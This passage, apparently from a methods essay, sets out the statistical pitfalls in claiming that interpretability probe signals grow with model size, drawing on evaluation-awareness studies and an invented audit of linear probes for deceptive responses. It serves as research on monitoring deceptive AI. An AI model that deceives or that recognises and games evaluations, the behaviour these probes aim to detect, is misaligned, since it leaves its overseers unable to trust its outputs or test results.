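where $\sigma_{\text{design}}$ is the variation due to differences in shape and recipe, $\sigma_{\text{seed}}$ is the variation between training runs of the same design, and $\sigma_{\text{test}}$ is the noise from a limited set of prompts. Suppose these are 0.03, 0.02 and 0.025. The standard error is then 0.062. Using 100 times as many prompts would lower $\sigma_{\text{test}}$ to 0.0025, but the standard error would fall only to 0.051.

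A confidence interval can be far too narrow if it comes from resampling the wrong unit. *Interpretability Is Not Model-Specific* (2026) scores pairs of models and gives two 95% intervals for each average, one from resampling the pairs and one from resampling the models. In one condition, the average is −149, and the interval is −162 to −137 from resampling pairs and −185 to −116 from resampling models. The second interval is almost three times as wide because one unusual model affects every pair that includes it.

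### Variation between training seeds

Developers usually release one training run at each size, so a reader can't tell whether a model's score is typical of its design. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) addressed this by adding nine more versions of each of five small Pythia models, with 14 to 410 million parameters. Including the originals, there are ten runs at each size, which differ only in their random seeds.

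Most results varied little between seeds, including the scores of probes for seven language tasks, such as recognising parts of speech and sentiment. These scores also rose with model size, which is good evidence that growth in a probe score can persist across seeds. Answers to individual multiple-choice questions varied more. Agreement between runs of the same size was about 0.5, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, so two runs with nearly the same accuracy can get different questions right.

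Two of the ten 410-million-parameter runs were exceptions, and their performance dropped suddenly during training. A researcher who picked one of the ten at random would have a 20% chance of getting an outlier, and might then report that the signal stops growing at that size. If every new run carried the same 20% risk, the median score would come from an outlier about 10% of the time with three new runs and about 6% with five. It is unclear whether larger models are more prone to such failures, since two outliers placed at random among the 50 runs would share a size about 18% of the time.

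An effect that is consistent across seeds on an average score can also vary widely on an individual test. *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) tests a preliminary training stage on synthetic data, using three seeds of a 3-billion-parameter model. The stage raised the average benchmark score by 1.7 to 1.9 points for every seed. But its effect on a grammar test ranged from −0.3 to +0.9 points, so a single run could have suggested either harm or benefit.

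The problem is worse for abilities that a run either learns or fails to learn. Zhao and colleagues trained 80 small models per configuration to turn statements into questions, then tested whether they had learned the correct grammatical rule. Three-layer models mostly scored around 70%. Most six-layer models scored 100%, but some scored 0%. Comparing one run at each depth could therefore show a rise of about 30 points or a fall of about 70. Using the same seed number at both depths wouldn't help, because it produces unrelated starting weights in models of different shapes.

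Attention-based signals may be especially prone to this. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) also studies ten runs at each of the five small Pythia sizes. It finds that abilities appear abruptly during training when a model learns the attention patterns a task needs, and that the timing varies randomly.

Repeating a probe on one trained model doesn't show how much the score varies between training runs. Carmichael reported a standard deviation of only 0.001 for his score on Pythia-410M, but he ran all seven probes on the same trained model. The nine extra training runs of Pythia-410M have the same 24 layers and 16 heads that he associates with low scores. If they also scored about 0.10, the low score would be unlikely to be due to chance in a single training run.

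In *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, Trott (2025) measured how strongly attention heads attend to the previous token, using nine seeds at each of four Pythia sizes. In larger models, this attention appeared earlier in training and reached a higher peak ($p < 0.001$ for both).

The 36 runs separate the trend from seed variation well, but they include only four designs, so they can't separate the effect of size from that of other differences between the designs. Trott also took the highest score among all of a model's heads. The 70-million-parameter model has 48 heads and the 410-million-parameter model has 384, so the larger model's higher peak could come partly from taking the maximum over more heads.

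Training a large model several times is rarely affordable. Van der Wal and colleagues mention a set of ten runs with 7 billion parameters, but the checkpoints aren't public. Researchers who study released models should therefore state that each point on their plot comes from a single training run.

### Pooling families

Combining models from several families adds points to a plot, but it can also create a trend that appears in none of them. Suppose family A has models with 0.3, 1 and 4 billion parameters, all scoring 0.60, and family B has models with 8 and 70 billion, both scoring 0.75. A line fitted to all five points rises by about 0.07 per tenfold increase in size, because the larger models come from the higher-scoring family.

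The number of families also limits how far a result generalises. If slopes vary between families with a standard deviation of 0.1, the 95% margin on their average is ±0.25 with three families, ±0.12 with five and ±0.07 with ten. These margins assume that the families are a fair sample, but Trott points out that they aren't, because developers build models for particular research or commercial purposes rather than to cover the range of possible designs.

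### Ten models behind a power law

Evaluation awareness is a useful test case because two studies of it used nearly the same method and reached different conclusions. In *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models*, Chaudhary and colleagues built probes from 203 contrasting prompts and described how far the best layer's AUROC was from 0.5 as a power law in model size. The text gives no exponent, goodness of fit or confidence interval for the power law.

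The abstract refers to 15 models from four families, but after excluding Qwen 2.5, the researchers list only ten for the main analysis.

| Family | Sizes, billions of parameters | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 0.27, 1, 4, 12, 27 | 5 |
| Phi-3 | 3.6, 14 | 2 |
| Llama 3.1 | 8, 70 | 2 |
| GPT-OSS | 20 | 1 |

Only Gemma 3 has enough sizes to show the shape of a trend. If size had no effect, the signal would still rise in both the Phi-3 and Llama pairs one time in four, and a single GPT-OSS model can't show growth. The two smallest models are from Gemma and the largest is from Llama, so comparing small and large models on the pooled curve also means comparing families. The researchers call the differences between families minor, but this is hard to check when three of the four families have at most two models.

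Excluding Qwen is a more serious problem. Chaudhary and colleagues justified it by citing unusual layer patterns and earlier reports that Qwen models had seen benchmark questions in training. They also state that, contrary to their hypothesis, Qwen's scores didn't rise with size. Removing a family that contradicts a trend makes the trend look more general than it is, even if there are other reasons to distrust that family. They did publish the excluded results in an appendix.

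The choice of chat template adds further uncertainty, because GPT-OSS-20B's peak score depended on it and no other model was tested this way. Since each developer supplies its own template, some of the differences between families may come from formatting. Repeating the template test on the smallest and largest Gemma models would show whether the rise within that family depends on the template.

### Eleven models with more sizes per family

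Manek applied a similar method to 11 models, building the probes from 203 prompt pairs and testing them on the same 400 prompts. Depth here is the best layer's position as a fraction of all layers.

| Model | Best AUROC | Depth of best layer |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5, 0.5 billion | 0.711 | 0.33 |
| Qwen 2.5, 1.5 billion | 0.791 | 0.96 |
| Qwen 2.5, 3 billion | 0.792 | 0.97 |
| Qwen 2.5, 7 billion | 0.690 | 0.56 |
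| Qwen 2.5, 14 billion | 0.754 | 0.02 |
| Qwen 2.5, 32 billion | 0.730 | 0.03 |
| Gemma 2, 2 billion | 0.756 | 0.89 |
| Gemma 2, 9 billion | 0.660 | 0.98 |
| Gemma 2, 27 billion | 0.586 | 0.30 |
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion | 0.873 | 0.38 |
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion | 0.694 | 0.43 |

Each AUROC has a standard error of about 0.025, so some of the changes between Qwen sizes are within the noise, such as the drop of 0.024 between 14 and 32 billion parameters. The drop from 3 to 7 billion is about 3 standard errors and probably isn't just noise, although it is the largest of 15 possible differences and so partly selected by chance. Together, the six scores vary more than noise from the test prompts would explain ($p \approx 0.015$), but they show no clear direction, since the larger model scores higher in 7 of the 15 pairs.

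The fall of 0.170 in Gemma 2 is more than 4 standard errors, so noise from the test prompts is unlikely to explain it. Choosing the best layer doesn't explain it either, since that inflates weak scores more than strong ones.

A difference in scoring might explain part of the disagreement. Manek reports the highest AUROC, whereas Chaudhary and colleagues report the greatest distance from 0.5. A layer in the largest Gemma model with an AUROC of 0.20 would therefore count as a strong signal in their study but not in his. Because the sign of his probes is arbitrary, he should check for such layers before concluding that the signal weakened. The models' own answers also became less accurate, which makes this explanation less likely.

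Manek concludes that a universal power law doesn't hold, and his Gemma results support him. But they don't refute the rise Chaudhary and colleagues reported in Gemma 3, because he tested Gemma 2. He also used Llama 3.2 instead of Llama 3.1 and didn't test any Phi-3 or GPT-OSS models. He criticizes the earlier study for typically having only one or two sizes per family, which is fair for three of its families but not for Gemma 3.

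The studies agree where they overlap. Neither found a steady rise in Qwen 2.5, and both found that the 32-billion-parameter model's best layer was near the start. Manek tested whether the Qwen models had memorised the benchmark by giving each model the first 60% of a question and comparing its continuation with the real one. The continuations matched the real text poorly in every family, and Qwen did not differ meaningfully from the other two. Simple memorisation is therefore an unlikely reason for Qwen's pattern, though Manek accepts that the models may have read about AI evaluation more generally.

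Manek's main finding is that the best layer moves from late to early as models grow. Chaudhary and colleagues provide some unplanned support, since the best layer in the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model was layer 3. Neither study reports how uncertain the best layer's position is. If an early and a late layer have nearly equal scores, changing a few test prompts could move the best layer from one end of the model to the other. Resampling the prompts and recording the best layer each time would show how often this happens.

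The meaning of an early peak is also uncertain. Manek suggests that larger models may encode the context more abstractly and make it available in earlier layers. But a model has done little processing after only two or three layers, so the probe may be detecting wording or format. New test prompts might change either study's trend.

### Slopes within families

A better analysis of many models starts by estimating a separate slope for each family. In Manek's data, the AUROC falls by 0.01 per tenfold increase in size in Qwen 2.5, 0.15 in Gemma 2 and 0.38 in Llama 3.2. The Llama slope rests on two closely spaced sizes, and Manek draws no conclusion about scaling from that family. The 95% interval for Qwen's slope runs from −0.10 to 0.08, which includes the rise of about 0.07 that Nayan and colleagues found in the answers of 37 models, so even Qwen's six sizes can't exclude growth at that rate.

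The three slopes average −0.18, with a 95% interval from −0.64 to 0.28 when each family counts as one observation. Manek's data therefore show that evaluation awareness doesn't always rise with model size, but they don't establish that it usually falls.

With more families, a mixed-effects model can estimate the average slope and the variation between families together:

$$y_{fij} = (\beta_0 + a_f) + (\beta_1 + b_f)\log_{10} N_{fi} + m_{fi} + e_{fij}$$

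Here $y_{fij}$ is measurement $j$ on model $i$ in family $f$, $N_{fi}$ is that model's parameter count, and $\beta_1$ is the average slope. The terms $a_f$ and $b_f$ give each family its own level and slope, $m_{fi}$ is how far a model departs from its family's line, and $e_{fij}$ is the remaining noise. The researcher should subtract each family's average log size from the log sizes of its models to keep differences between families out of the slope.

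Leaving out $m_{fi}$ treats repeated measurements of one model as if they came from several models. Carmichael, for example, applied seven probes to each of 17 models from six families. An analysis that treated all 119 measurements as independent found a significant effect of size ($F = 11.06$, $p \approx 0.001$), but including a random effect for each model raised the p-value to 0.285. Carmichael rightly prefers the second analysis, which provides little evidence of a trend.

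The variation in slopes, $b_f$, between families matters as much as their average. If the average slope is 0.05 but the standard deviation is 0.10, about 30% of families would show a decline. A mixed-effects model estimates this variation poorly with only three or four families, so a plot of each family's slope is more informative.

Repeating the analysis with one family left out each time shows whether the result depends on a particular developer. Carmichael did this for a test of whether families differ in his score, which gave $p = 0.053$ with every family included. The p-value was 0.125 without GPT-2, 0.061 without Gemma, and 0.002 without Llama. Only the last is below the usual threshold of 0.05, although he describes the result as still significant in every case. The evidence for a difference between families is strongest without Llama, probably because the Llama models differ so much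 from one another.

The same check would be useful for the evaluation-awareness power law. Leaving out Llama 3.1 would remove the only model above 27 billion parameters, and leaving out Gemma 3 would remove every model below 3.6 billion. If the slope changed much in either case, the data wouldn't support a forecast across the whole range.

### Predicting a larger model before measuring it

A trend fitted to every available model has not yet predicted anything. A stronger test is to hold back the largest model:

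1. Fit the trend on the smaller models, using settings that don't depend on the large model's results.
2. Write down a prediction for the large model, with an interval that includes the scatter between models.
3. Write down a simple alternative, such as no change from the largest model in the fit.
4. Measure the large model and report the errors of both predictions.

A researcher who tested only the three smallest Qwen models would have seen AUROC rise from 0.711 to 0.792. A straight line through those three scores, with model size on a logarithmic axis, predicts 0.84 at 7 billion parameters and 0.92 at 32 billion. The measured scores were 0.690 and 0.730, so predicting no change from 0.792 would have been more accurate at both sizes. With only three points, the 95% prediction interval at 7 billion parameters runs from about 0.30 to well above 1, the highest possible AUROC. Reporting that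 interval with the forecast would have shown that the line was of no use for prediction.

One successful prediction is only modest evidence, especially if the held-back model is slightly larger than the others or if the no-change prediction does equally well. Success in several families would be more convincing. Holding back an entire family instead tests whether the trend applies to another developer's designs.

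Guide Labs' *Interpretability Has Scaling Laws* (2026) claims success in using much smaller models to predict a larger one. The company builds models with a module that divides their internal representations into concepts, and it fitted trends to four measures of how well the module works. According to the company, three of the measures in its 8-billion-parameter model were close to the predictions, and the fourth was better than predicted, which still counts as a forecasting error.

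Guide Labs also found that total training compute was an incomplete predictor. Formulas based on compute alone had an $R^2$ between 0.49 and 0.75, while formulas with separate terms for parameters and training tokens reached 0.62 to 0.94. The second kind has two extra constants, and adding constants tends to improve the fit by itself. Still, models trained with the same compute can differ in both size and amount of data, so a study should record both.

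These are the company's own results, and its post gives no prediction intervals. Its models are also trained to represent labelled concepts, so success in predicting how well they do this is weak evidence that probe scores in ordinary models can be forecast the same way.

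## A procedure for testing a claim of growth

Interpretability has no standard procedure for checking whether a signal grows with model size. Barez and colleagues describe the lack of shared evaluation protocols as a persistent problem, and say that many papers don't adequately compare new methods with simple alternatives such as behavioural tests or random activations. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) rates four kinds of interpretability method on falsifiability, reproducibility and predictability. Probing gets a pass for reproducibility and a "maybe" for the other two.

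More guidance exists for ordinary benchmarks. *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* introduces a draft of voluntary practices that NIST, the US standards institute, released for public comment in January 2026. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which represents nine countries and the European Union, gives similar advice to independent evaluators in *Best Practice* (2026). Both documents cover model outputs rather than internal signals, but much of their advice also applies to probes.

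### Nine steps, roughly cheapest first

| Step | Explanation it removes | Main cost | Result that sinks the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Write down the quantity, the claim and the smallest growth that would matter | A measure or claim chosen to fit the results | A few hours of writing | The score can't measure the property claimed |
| 2. Rerun the whole analysis on shuffled data at each size | Chance scores that rise with width or depth | Computation on stored activations | The large model scores no higher than its shuffled runs |
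| 3. Choose layers, doses and the probe's sign on separate data | Luck in picking the best setting | Fewer items for the final score | The growth disappears on the remaining data |
| 4. Plot learning curves | Too few training examples at one size | More labelled examples | The small model catches up |
| 5. Plot raw scores and baselines separately | A baseline that changes with size | Running a text-only classifier | Only the baseline changed |
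| 6. Calculate an interval for the difference | Noise from the choice of test items | Almost nothing | The whole interval lies below the smallest growth that matters |
| 7. Test the same probes on new data | A shortcut in the original dataset | Building or finding another dataset | The growth appears only on the original data |
| 8. Add sizes, then a second family | Peculiarities of one model or developer | A full analysis of every added model | The other sizes or the second family don't follow the trend |
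| 9. Intervene on the activations | Information that the model doesn't use | Thousands of generated responses | A random direction has the same effect |

The first step, preregistration, takes the least effort and is easy to skip. The International Network considers it best practice for a team to document and approve its experiments, along with draft reports of the results, before starting work on the model. For a claim of growth, the document should include the last column of the table, because a claim is falsifiable only if its author can name a result that would count against it.

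Shuffled runs at one model size can't replace those at another, because the null score can differ between sizes. Carmichael found that a random, untrained probe scored 0.078 on the 70-million-parameter Pythia model, higher than on the larger Pythia models. Comparing the smallest model's signal with a larger model's null score would therefore have made that signal look stronger than it was.

For the third step, the International Network advises evaluators to tune their settings on one set of items and report results on another. It calls failing to do this "one of the most common and consequential mistakes" in drawing out a model's abilities. It suggests using 70–80% of items for tuning as a starting point, but a probe study that searches only over layers can probably tune on fewer and keep more for the final score.

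Software makes the sixth step easy when the score is an average over items. *evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026) describes a program that computes a paired difference, a confidence interval and a p-value from a table of item scores with one command. Chandrahas applied it to a published ranking of nine models and found that three of the eight gaps between neighbouring models were not significant after correction for multiple comparisons. AUROC is not an average over items, so it needs the paired bootstrap described earlier.

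Keeping related items together can widen the interval considerably. In *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, it tripled the standard error on one reading-comprehension benchmark. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites another 2026 study as finding that the standard errors reported in typical evaluations are 40–60% too small.

*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (NIST, 2026) makes a related distinction between a model's accuracy on a fixed set of questions and its accuracy on the broader population of similar questions. Two models can differ significantly on the first but not the second. A claim of growth usually concerns the broader population, so it should use the interval for that population, which is wider.

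Some claims need more than these nine steps. For example, a claim that size matters beyond general capability also needs a comparison between models of matched capability.

### An invented audit

This example is invented. A team trains linear probes to distinguish deceptive from honest responses in two models from one family, with 1 billion and 70 billion parameters. It tests them on 400 responses from each model, half of them deceptive. The best layer's AUROC differs from 0.5 by 0.08 in the small model and by 0.24 in the large one. The team reports in its draft that the deception signal triples with scale.

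In the first step, the team replaces "deception signal" with "AUROC of a linear probe for instructed deception" and decides that growth of less than 0.05 would make no practical difference.

The team then shuffles the labels 200 times and repeats the search over layers each time. The maximum distance from 0.5 averages 0.065 in the small model and 0.077 in the large one. Subtracting these averages from the observed distances leaves 0.015 and 0.163, so the threefold growth appears to become elevenfold.

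That ratio is meaningless because its denominator, the small model's corrected score, is compatible with no signal. About one shuffled run in seven gives the small model a distance of 0.08 or more. The ratio would have been 6.5 if the small model's raw distance had been 0.09, 33 if it had been 0.07, and negative if it had been 0.06. Over the same range, the difference between the corrected scores varies only from 0.138 to 0.168. The team should therefore report the difference, which was 0.160 before correction and 0.148 after.

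Even the corrected difference understates the growth, because one group of layers in the large model clearly outscores the rest, so the search barely inflated that model's score. When the team chooses the layer and sign on separate data, the AUROC is 0.51 for the small model and 0.73 for the large one. This difference of 0.22 is larger than the one the team first measured.

| Stage of the invented audit | 1 billion | 70 billion | Growth |
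|---|---|---|---|
| Best distance from 0.5 | 0.08 | 0.24 | 0.16 |
| After subtracting the average shuffled maximum | 0.015 | 0.163 | 0.148 |
| AUROC, with layer and sign chosen on separate data | 0.51 | 0.73 | 0.22 |
| AUROC, with four times the training data | 0.55 | 0.73 | 0.18 |
| AUROC on responses matched for wording | 0.54 | 0.66 | 0.12 |
| AUROC on a new dataset | 0.50 | 0.61 | 0.11 |

Learning curves show that the small model's probe needed more data. With four times as many training responses, its AUROC rises to 0.55 and levels off, while the large model's stays at 0.73. The growth is now 0.18, with a 95% interval from 0.11 to 0.25.

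A classifier that reads only the text has an AUROC of 0.52 on the small model's responses and 0.64 on the large one's, so the large model's lies are easier to recognise from their wording. AUROCs aren't additive, so the team can't remove the effect of wording by subtracting these scores from the probes' scores. Instead, it selects 240 responses from each model so that the text classifier has similar score distributions for honest and deceptive responses. On these, the probes score 0.54 and 0.66, a growth of 0.12 with an interval from 0.02 to 0.22. Some growth seems to remain after controlling for wording, but the team can't be sure that it exceeds 0.05.

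The next step is to test the probes on a role-play dataset that was not used to train or tune them. The small model's probe scores 0.50 and the large model's scores 0.61, with an interval for the growth of 0.04 to 0.18. The large model's probe has therefore learned something that applies beyond the original prompts, though it performs much worse on the new ones.

The team then changes its claim after testing an intermediate model. If the AUROC rose linearly with the logarithm of model size, the 8-billion-parameter model would score about 0.64, but it scores 0.72, almost the same as the largest model. The measured growth from 8 to 70 billion parameters is 0.01, with an interval from −0.05 to 0.07. In a second family, models with 2 and 32 billion parameters score 0.66 and 0.65, and the interval for their difference runs from −0.08 to 0.06. Neither interval rules out growth of 0.05, so the team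 can say only that it found no clear growth in these comparisons.

Finally, the team adds each probe's direction to the activations of the first family's models at a range of doses, and does the same with random directions matched for impact. At doses chosen without looking at the results, the probe's direction raises the share of false answers by 2 percentage points in the 1-billion-parameter model, 11 points in the 8-billion model and 12 points in the 70-billion model. The random directions raise it by 1 or 2 points. This is evidence that the probe's direction influences deception in the two larger models, but it shows no clear difference between them.

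The team can defend this claim: "In one model family, a linear probe for instructed deception scored higher at 8 and 70 billion parameters than at 1 billion. Differences in wording may explain part of the rise. We found no clear rise from 8 to 70 billion parameters, or between two models in a second family." This is much weaker than claiming that the signal triples with scale, but a developer can still learn from it that a test on the smallest model could have missed a usable probe.

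### Wordings matched to the evidence

Claims are often worded more strongly than the measurements justify. Each wording in the next table needs the evidence beside it and the evidence in all the rows above.

| Wording | Additional evidence |
|---|---|
| "The probe scored higher in this model" | Raw scores for both models and a description of every setting tried |
| "The two classes were easier to separate in this model" | Shuffled runs, settings chosen on separate data, level learning curves and an interval for the difference |
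| "Deception was easier to read out in this model" | Text-only baselines and transfer to data with different shortcuts |
| "Readout improved with size in this family" | At least four sizes, with an interval for the slope |
| "Readout tends to improve with size" | Separate slopes in several families and a successful prediction for a model held back from the fit |
| "The property strengthens with scale" | Matching changes in behaviour or intervention effects, and evidence that architecture and training don't explain the trend |

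The audit supports the third wording for the 70-billion-parameter model compared with the 1-billion-parameter one, though some doubt remains about the influence of wording. The successful intervention doesn't justify the last wording, because the evidence for the fourth and fifth is missing.

Carmichael's paper includes a similar table that pairs each claim with a type of evidence. The table separates the controlled comparison within the Pythia suite from observational comparisons between developers. The paper's title, *Architecture Determines Observability of Transformers*, makes a general causal claim, although the controlled evidence comes from one suite.

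### When the large model is expensive

A developer could object that it lacks the resources to run full controls on the largest models, and that waiting for them could delay a warning about a dangerous model. The International Network accepts that evaluators with limited resources must prioritise, but does not say which practices should come first.

Most of the early steps take little compute, however, because they reuse activations from a single run. For a model with 80 layers and a width of 8,192, storing one token's activations from every layer for 10,000 responses takes about 13 gigabytes at 16-bit precision. The team can then shuffle labels, choose layers and calculate intervals without running the model again. In the audit, 200 shuffles over 26 layers in one model and 80 in the other require 21,200 probe fits. At one second each, these take about six hours on a single processor core.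 *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) similarly notes that controls for methods applied after training require no retraining, and that several need one forward pass or less.

Interventions take more compute, since testing five doses under three conditions on 400 prompts requires 6,000 responses from each model. An outside researcher may be unable to afford the eighth step, which may call for an intermediate size or a second training run that the developer never produced. In that case, the researcher can still publish using a wording from higher up the table.

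A warning usually doesn't have to wait for a claim about scale, so delay usually isn't a serious concern. If a probe finds signs of deception in a new model, the developer can report the score, the shuffled runs and the result on separate data within days, and investigate the trend later. Preregistration also saves time, because the team can write and test its code on a small model before the large one is ready.

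The objection is stronger when the trend itself is the warning, as when a developer must decide whether to prepare for a capability that the next model may have. The decision then depends on the cost of each kind of error. If $q$ is the probability that the growth is real, acting on it makes sense when

$$q > \frac{C_{\text{false}}}{C_{\text{false}} + C_{\text{missed}}}$$

where $C_{\text{false}}$ is the cost of acting on growth that isn't real, and $C_{\text{missed}}$ is the cost of failing to act on growth that is.

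Suppose evaluation awareness seems to be growing, and the developer would respond by adding tests that are harder for a model to recognise. If missing real growth would be 20 times as bad as running unnecessary tests, the developer should add them once the probability that the growth is real exceeds about 5%. A few of the controls that take little effort could be enough to tell whether it does.

Suppose a deception probe seems to improve with model size, and the developer wants to rely on it instead of human review for the next model. Trusting growth that isn't real would be a worse mistake than doing unnecessary review. If it would be 20 times as harmful, the probability that the growth is real should exceed about 95% before the developer relies on the probe, which calls for the full procedure. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025) notes that unstable estimates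 can create unjustified confidence in a model's safety properties.

The probability $q$ depends not only on the p-value but also on how plausible the growth was beforehand and how well the study ruled out other explanations, so it isn't simply 1 minus the p-value. Researchers can rarely calculate $q$ precisely. Comparing the two thresholds still shows why the same evidence may justify taking a precaution but not relaxing one.

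### What a minimal report should contain

A short table and a page of methods would let readers judge most claims of growth. They should include:

- the exact quantity, the wording of the claim, the smallest growth that matters, and whether the team chose these before seeing the results;
- each model's parameter count, width, depth, family and known differences in training, and the number of training runs behind each point;
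- the number of items in each class and each group of related items, with the number excluded at each size;
- every layer, token position, dose and probe setting tried, and the data used to choose among them;
- signed raw scores, shuffled scores and baselines in separate columns;
- the difference between models, with its interval;
- results for every model tested, including any that the main analysis leaves out.

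A finding of no growth needs the same detail, because a small study can easily miss a real change. In the audit, 400 responses gave the team an 80% chance of detecting growth of about 0.10. For the same chance of detecting growth of 0.05, the team would need about 1,500. Ordinary benchmarks require similar numbers. In a worked example, *Adding Error Bars to Evals* calculates that detecting a difference of 3 percentage points takes about 970 questions.

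An equivalence test can show that any growth is too small to matter. The researcher sets a margin in advance and checks whether the confidence interval for the growth, usually 90%, lies entirely within it. Carmichael used such a test, with a margin of 0.03, to show that linear and nonlinear probes gave equivalent scores across ten models. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* combines equivalence tests with a comparison of two samples from the same model. A researcher could use the same check here, because any growth found between those samples would be an error in the procedure.
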